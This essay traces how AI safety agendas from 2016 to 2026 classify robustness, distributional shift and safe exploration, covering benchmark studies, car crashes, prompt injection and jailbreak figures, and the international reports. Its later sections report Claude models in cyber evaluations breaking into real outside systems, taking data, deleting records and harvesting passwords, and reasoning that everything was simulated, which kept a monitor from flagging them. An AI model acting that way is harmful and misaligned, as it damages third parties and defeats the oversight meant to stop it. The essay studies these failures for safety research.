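*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) may have dropped safe exploration because enough researchers were already working on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had found a lot of existing research on the topic. But the same reasoning would have excluded adversarial robustness, which had far more researchers and still gained a heading in 2021.

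In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner and Acharya (2022) measured how crowded robustness research was, using a map that groups scientific papers by their citations. The three groups with a lot of robustness research contained 6,154 papers in total. The largest had 4,406, almost all about creating adversarial examples or defending against them.

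These groups contained almost no papers from before 2014. They grew slowly from around 2015 and rapidly from around 2017. The two most cited papers, from 2014 and 2015, predate both agendas. The 2021 agenda therefore gave a heading to an already popular subject, which its neglectedness rating reflects. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems.

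Toner and Acharya included safe exploration in their search terms, but none of the 13 groups on their shortlist was about it. This seems to contradict Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding, but the two studies used different methods. A subject forms a group on Toner and Acharya's map only if its papers mostly cite one another, and work on safe exploration may be spread among papers on robotics, control and ordinary reinforcement learning. They warn that some research on learned rewards could be missing for this reason. They did not search for distributional shift because the term is common throughout machine learning.

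A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading conferences between 2019 and 2026. It found 298 on adversarial robustness, far fewer than the thousands that Toner and Acharya had found by 2022. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022, but the classifier found only 31 safety papers of any kind for 2021.

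The newer count covers fewer publication venues and defines safety more narrowly, focusing on the most advanced models and on systems with the wrong goals. Its 17 subjects do not include safe exploration or distributional shift, so it cannot be used to tell whether work on either declined. Adversarial robustness was a small subject under this definition but a huge one under Toner and Acharya's broader definition, and the low neglectedness rating makes sense only under the broader one.

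Crowding explains why a research problem would get a low rating better than it explains why safe exploration no longer has its own heading. Hendrycks and colleagues never say that they removed it because too many people were working on it.

### Different authors

Only Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both agendas. Of the two new authors in 2021, Hendrycks had built benchmarks for corrupted images and unfamiliar inputs, and Carlini was known for breaking published defences. The 2021 citations reflect their backgrounds. Two of the three existing benchmarks in the section on rare events are Hendrycks's. Carlini co-wrote both papers that the agenda cites as evidence that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks, and at least two others cited in the same section.

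Amodei, who had co-written the 2019 Safety Gym paper, was not an author of the 2021 agenda, so one of the main supporters of safe exploration was missing. The way other researchers grouped the problems also suggests that the choice of authors mattered. According to Toner and Acharya, DeepMind described robustness in 2018 as covering distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration. The research of those years did not require separating the three.

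A lack of expertise cannot explain the missing heading, because Schulman was a specialist in reinforcement learning and the 2021 agenda cites his work on how trained agents perform on new game levels. The newcomers were also not the only source of the interest in attacks, since Steinhardt had moved towards the subject by 2018, when he co-wrote a paper on certified defences.

The change of authors is still the best explanation for which problems appear under Robustness, because it accounts for both the greater prominence of attacks and the emphasis on extreme benchmarks. But research on attacks also grew rapidly in the five years between the papers. Comparing two papers isn't enough to separate the two influences, especially since nobody outside the group knows who argued for which heading.

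### Failures outside the model

Some critics think both the old and new headings overlook how systems fail in practice. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the 2016 problems with real cases. Their sources date from 2020 or earlier, so the paper does not cover the 2021 agenda.

Their main cases for safe exploration are two fatal car crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The software had not recognised her as a pedestrian, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check recordings of operators but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board officially attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

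In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida hit a truck because the system could not tell the truck's white side from the sky. The car gave no warning and did not brake. The driver could have overridden the system but was not ready to. Investigators named overreliance on automation as a cause and found that the car's checks on the driver's use of the steering wheel had not kept him engaged.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that the main failure in both cases was in how people used the safety features, not in how the features worked. Invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that cars misread 1,000 dangerous situations, and that an attentive driver prevents 90% of the resulting crashes, but drivers are attentive only 30% of the time:

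| Change | Misread situations | Time attentive | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30% | 730 |
| Better recognition | 500 | 30% | 365 |
| Better recognition, but drivers trust the car more | 500 | 10% | 455 |
| Drivers always attentive | 1,000 | 100% | 100 |

In this case, a company would prevent more crashes by keeping drivers attentive than by halving its model's errors. Part of the benefit of a better model also disappears if drivers respond by watching less carefully.

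The crashes do not fit the 2016 problem closely, because the cars were using what they had already learned, not experimenting. Raji and Dobbe use the term more broadly, for any harm that arises while developers collect data or train a system. In that sense, companies were experimenting on public roads, and pedestrians had not agreed to take part. The 2021 agenda relies heavily on self-driving cars for its examples, but none of its problems covers this risk.

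Another of their cases resembles distributional shift, although they discuss it under scalable oversight. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson system. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. In 2018, US regulators approved a new type of cancer drug after results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. A system that learns from large numbers of examples may not respond to a single convincing study as a person can.

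The 2021 agenda partly answers the objection. It covers overreliance and high reliability organisations under Monitoring and acknowledges that "techno-solutionism has limitations", but its remedies are still mostly technical. Better calibration might have helped the Tesla driver know when to take over, but it would not have made Uber's managers check on their operators. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, later made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report.

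The cases show that a list of machine learning problems leaves out some of what makes deployed systems dangerous. They do not show that technical robustness is unimportant, since a car that had recognised the pedestrian might not have killed her. Nor can they show how often organisational failures are decisive, because Raji and Dobbe chose them to fit the 2016 descriptions.

### Two papers and a whole field

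The two agendas are not independent samples of opinion. They have only eight authors between them. Four of the 2016 authors advised Open Philanthropy, which also gave a fellowship to Hendrycks, a 2021 author.

The field is very large by comparison. *AI safety*, a statistics page from the Emerging Technology Observatory, counts 11,829 English-language safety articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024. That is 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide.

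Surveys are better evidence of what researchers in general want. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, 68% of machine learning researchers said that the field should give safety higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The surveys may have defined safety differently, which could account for some of the increase. The figures also cover safety as a whole, so they do not show whether researchers had come to prefer work on attacks to work on exploration.

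The two agendas are good evidence of what their authors recommended and to whom, but much weaker evidence of what other researchers did. The 2022 post gave transparency, the study of how models work inside, only one dot for tractability, with the comment that the area had never found "a solid line of attack". But in the conference count, interpretability, which is largely the same subject, overtook adversarial robustness in 2023 and became the largest area of safety research.

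## 2022 to 2026: How later agendas classify the same problems

Much of the evidence behind the 2021 Robustness section came from image classifiers. Safety researchers then turned to language models and, from 2023, to agents built on them, which can browse the web, run code and send messages. Larger models also performed better on many unfamiliar inputs without any special effort, which raised the question of whether safety researchers still needed to work on distributional shift.

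### Shift and general capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested which safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable. Hendrycks, the first author of the 2021 agenda, was a co-author. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. With principal component analysis, they found the weighted sum of these scores on which the models differed most. This single capabilities score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the n models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings:

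correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. For image classifiers, ImageNet accuracy replaced the capabilities score. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. The capability tests themselves correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

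| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A: natural photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI: language questions chosen because older models got them wrong | 81.5% |
| Calibration error on language questions | 20.1% |
| Calibration error on photographs | 15.2% |
| Resistance to three sets of attacks on chat models | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Resistance to small, deliberate changes to images | −41.8% |

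ImageNet-A is the benchmark closest to the 2016 problem of distributional shift, and scores on it correlate almost perfectly with capability. Ren and colleagues list it under adversarial robustness, although its photographs are unaltered. They advise researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow, which resembles the 2021 agenda's rule of choosing problems that progress in machine learning would not solve. Under this advice, the safety agenda would no longer include making models perform well on unfamiliar data, but it would still include getting them to recognize when they perform badly, because calibration hardly depends on accuracy. The evidence for keeping that second goal is indirect, however, because the calibration tests used ordinary data rather than unfamiliar data.

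There are two reasons to hesitate before dropping the first half. First, a correlation shows whether more capable models do better, but it doesn't measure how well any of them does. If five models, in order of capability, get 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the hard photographs right, the correlation is 100%, but the best model still gets half of them wrong. Second, although scale may eventually close the gap, people may rely on the models before then.

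Some of the overlap between robustness and capability also comes from how researchers measure robustness. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption tests, for example, a newer network had a lower total error on corrupted inputs than an old one, but corruption did not increase its error any less. Ren and colleagues observe that later work moved away from measures that control for capability.

### The reliability of agents

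Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from capability. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency.** Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? If it succeeds in a share p of its attempts, its score for the task is (2p − 1)².
- **Robustness.** How much of its accuracy does it keep when tools fail, data formats change or a user rephrases the instructions?
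- **Predictability.** Does its confidence indicate whether it has succeeded?
- **Safety.** How often does it break a rule, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and how much harm results?

Consistency has no counterpart in either agenda because it concerns repeated attempts at a task with the same input. Two agents could each succeed in 60% of their attempts at five tasks but differ in consistency. If the first always completes the same three tasks and always fails the other two, its consistency is 1. If the second completes each task in three out of five attempts, its consistency is 0.04. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but can't rely on the second for any of them.

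Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA for general research tasks and τ-bench for customer service tasks. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely at all on the research tasks, although accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some did much worse when instructions were reworded.

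Agents may have scored almost perfectly when tools failed or formats changed only because these tests were too easy. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the tests covered a small part of what agents meet in practice. The 2021 agenda had called for "wild" shifts for this reason.

Their measure of predictability is not fully separate from capability either. It is 1 minus the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and result. For a model that always states the same confidence,

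Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is right 95% of the time and gives its confidence as 90% has a Brier score of 0.05. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives its confidence as 60% is better calibrated but has a much worse score, 0.24. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of over 95% with accuracy, for both language and images. This flaw favours the newer, more accurate models, so it strengthens the main finding that overall reliability improved little. Rabanser and colleagues also report calibration by itself, which had improved noticeably. On the research tasks, however, the models' ability to tell successes from failures had not improved, and in some of the newest models it had got worse.

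One later paper leaves safety out of its overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. The 2016 agenda objected to maximising expected reward for the same reason. The paper separates robustness from predictability, as the 2021 agenda does, but excludes deliberate attacks, as the 2016 agenda did.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks and concluded that robustness "remains effectively unbenchmarked". They count hidden malicious instructions as a separate risk, so the gap presumably concerns disturbances other than attacks. They also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found that agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so a model's good rank on one safety benchmark did not predict its rank on another.

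### Attacks on language models and agents

People who attack language models fit Gilmer and colleagues' description of real attackers, because they can write any text they like. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read while working for somebody else. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues explain in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) that models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text.

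Prompt injections and jailbreaks belong in different parts of the 2021 agenda. A prompt injection resembles the altered stop sign because an outsider fools a system that its user depends on. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so it is also malicious use, which the agenda puts under Monitoring.

Early tests found that agents could be hijacked by injected instructions and would also carry out harmful requests without any attack. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which injected instructions succeeded against an agent based on GPT-4 in 24–47% of cases. In a 2025 benchmark, GPT-4o completed 48–55% of harmful tasks when asked directly and 73% with a jailbreak. Perfect resistance to the jailbreak would therefore have prevented only a quarter to a third of the harmful completions. Both models are old, so these figures do not measure how often current agents fail.

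The danger also exists outside laboratories. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw in 2025, and Microsoft repaired it.

One argument against working on attacks is that a sufficiently intelligent system would not fall for them. The negative correlations in *Safetywashing* suggest that capability alone had not made models more resistant by 2024, but they do not show that it made models more vulnerable. For images, Ren and colleagues compared mostly small networks that differed in how strongly their developers had trained them against attacks. Such training raises resistance and lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which could produce a negative correlation by itself. A weak chat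 model may fail to carry out a harmful request even when it does not refuse, and the benchmark counts this as a failed attack. Resistance to jailbreaks also had only a slight negative correlation with the computing power used in training, between −9% and −23%.

Defences remained unreliable in 2026. Casper and Mindermann (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that attackers can "consistently" get round the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. Syed and colleagues warn against comparing published defences directly, because the defences work at different points in a system. Some train the model to give trusted instructions more weight, while others limit which tools it may use. An agent with no access to a bank account cannot send an attacker money, even if the attacker fools it. In terms of the 2021 risk formula,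 limiting the agent's tools reduces the harm without making the model harder to fool.

### Agents that reached real systems

Safe exploration is still a problem for agents that learn by trial and error. Qi and colleagues recommend training from recorded data in fields such as healthcare, so that the agent does no damage while it learns. But the agent may then behave unpredictably if conditions differ even slightly from the recordings, a problem the 2016 agenda listed separately as distributional shift.

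Four incidents at Anthropic raise the question of whether language model agents have revived the problem in another form. The company disclosed three of them on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In September, it added a fourth and analysed the causes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

In each test, a Claude model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack.

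| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | A simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems after its own target shut down | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
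| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a company with nearly the same name as its target, and deleted records | A real company that was taking part in the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered another organisation's machine and collected passwords | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic believes that the 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in order to inspect them.

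### Exploration or recklessness?

Under the 2016 sorting rule, an exploration failure comes from false beliefs, and some of the evidence fits this. Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with altered text to test what changed the models' behaviour. When told outright in a message that a host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published its package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The internal model backed off every time when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, compared with 5.5% of the time without the statement.

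Two of the models also lacked a safe alternative, which the 2016 agenda had said an agent needs when it is unsure. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, failed because of another configuration error, and tried seven more times. In replays where the instructions let the internal model give up without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target.

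The 2016 idea of having an agent learn about danger in simulation before it acts in the real world assumes that the agent can tell the two apart. Mythos 5 treated the real internet as it would have treated an exercise, so its experience of simulations made it less careful.

In July, Anthropic largely accepted such an explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Since September, it has instead attributed them to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to complete a task.

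The main evidence for bias comes from showing single pieces of evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of these pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the original had clearly said so for about 1%. For the internal model, the figures were 66% and 31%. These models knew enough to recognise a real system, unlike a robot that has never seen a short circuit.

This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies did not see the earlier context, including the false statement that there was no internet access. A sensible agent would give that statement some weight. The copies also had to answer a direct question, while the original often did not address the matter.

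The evidence for recklessness is stronger. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued in about 45% of replays with or without the signs. Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company, and further proof made no difference. It was mistaken about what it was allowed to do, and it did respond to signs about permission. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero.

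A mistaken belief would not excuse the behaviour in any case. At one point in a replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Suppose that finding the secret is worth 10 points and damaging a real system costs 1,000. The expected value of continuing is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5

With these values, the model should stop unless the chance is below about 1%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to "1 to 2%" or less. A cautious decision rule does little good if an agent can revise its beliefs whenever they would require it to stop.

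The models were also not exploring in the full 2016 sense, because they were trying to solve one task rather than learn a better way of behaving. The internal model was unsure whether the internet was real and ran experiments to find out, as Amodei and colleagues had hoped agents would, but it drew the wrong conclusion. The conditions that made exploration dangerous were present again in these incidents, since agents took unfamiliar actions with lasting effects. False beliefs explain part of what happened, mainly for the internal model, while Anthropic's explanation fits Mythos 5 better.

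Anthropic was assessing its own products, relied heavily on other models to classify the results, and describes its evidence from inside the models as weak. It has also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. A separate case suggests the configuration error was not essential. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access.

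Anthropic then built a simulated version of the task. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In their harmful runs, the newer models always correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how well these rates predict behaviour on real systems. But the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 suggests that this kind of safety depends on training, not just on capability.

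### Monitors and persuasive reasoning

Anthropic also checked whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, used in its coding product, blocks dangerous actions before they happen. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that attack looked like an ordinary exercise.

Another monitor reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's written reasoning. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. However, it caught the internal model only because that model had written about the harm it caused.

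Mythos 5's reasoning affected the monitor much as an attack would, although nobody had designed it to deceive the monitor. The Road Runner agent had similarly got dangerous actions past the Blocker in 2017. Monitors therefore need to be robust too. A monitor that reads only a model's actions would avoid this weakness, but it would have missed the internal model. Using both kinds of monitor would have caught all three cases, but would also have raised more false alarms.

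### Categories in the 2026 international reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) was written for policymakers, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and divides malfunctions into reliability challenges and loss of control. Apart from systemic risks, this is close to Karnofsky's 2016 division between misuse and accidents. The report's list of risks has a category for people who use AI to attack others but no heading for attacks on AI systems.

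The Singapore Consensus groups research priorities by what researchers and institutions can do. Its four areas are risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and societal resilience. Casper and Mindermann made resilience a separate area in 2026 because growing harm from misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. This grouping follows the 2021 agenda more than the 2016 one.

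The table compares where each scheme puts the matters that the two original agendas treated differently:

| Scheme | Performing well under shift | Knowing when performance is bad | Attacks on the system | Damage from trying things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 agenda | Distributional shift | Distributional shift | A related problem | Safe exploration |
| 2021 agenda | Robustness | Monitoring | Robustness | Advice under Alignment |
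| Rabanser and colleagues | Robustness | Predictability | Excluded | Safety, as harm from broken rules |
| Singapore Consensus | Tests of real-world reliability | No separate heading | Defences for agents, and a principle of "adversarial resilience" | Confining agents so that mistakes stay contained |
| International AI Safety Report | Malfunctions | No separate heading | No separate heading among the risks | Malfunctions |

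Neither international report uses robustness as a main category. Where the term remains in use, its meaning still varies. Syed and colleagues put prompt injection under "safety and robustness", while Rabanser and colleagues use "robustness" only for unintended disturbances. Syed and colleagues also classify goal misgeneralisation as an alignment failure, although the 2021 agenda placed the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin under Robustness.

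Neither report has a heading for exploration, but the precautions proposed in 2016 have returned under other names. The consensus recommends confining agents to controlled environments, which resembles bounded exploration. Its companion report on agents adds "least privilege", giving an agent only the access it needs, and "interruptibility". These measures suit the Anthropic incidents because they do not depend on what the agent believes. For example, an agent without internet access cannot attack a real company, whether it is mistaken or reckless.

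The two reports are not independent evidence of agreement, because Bengio chairs one and sits on the steering committee of the other, and Casper and Mindermann worked on both. They are structured differently largely because one is meant to inform governments about risks and the other to recommend research.
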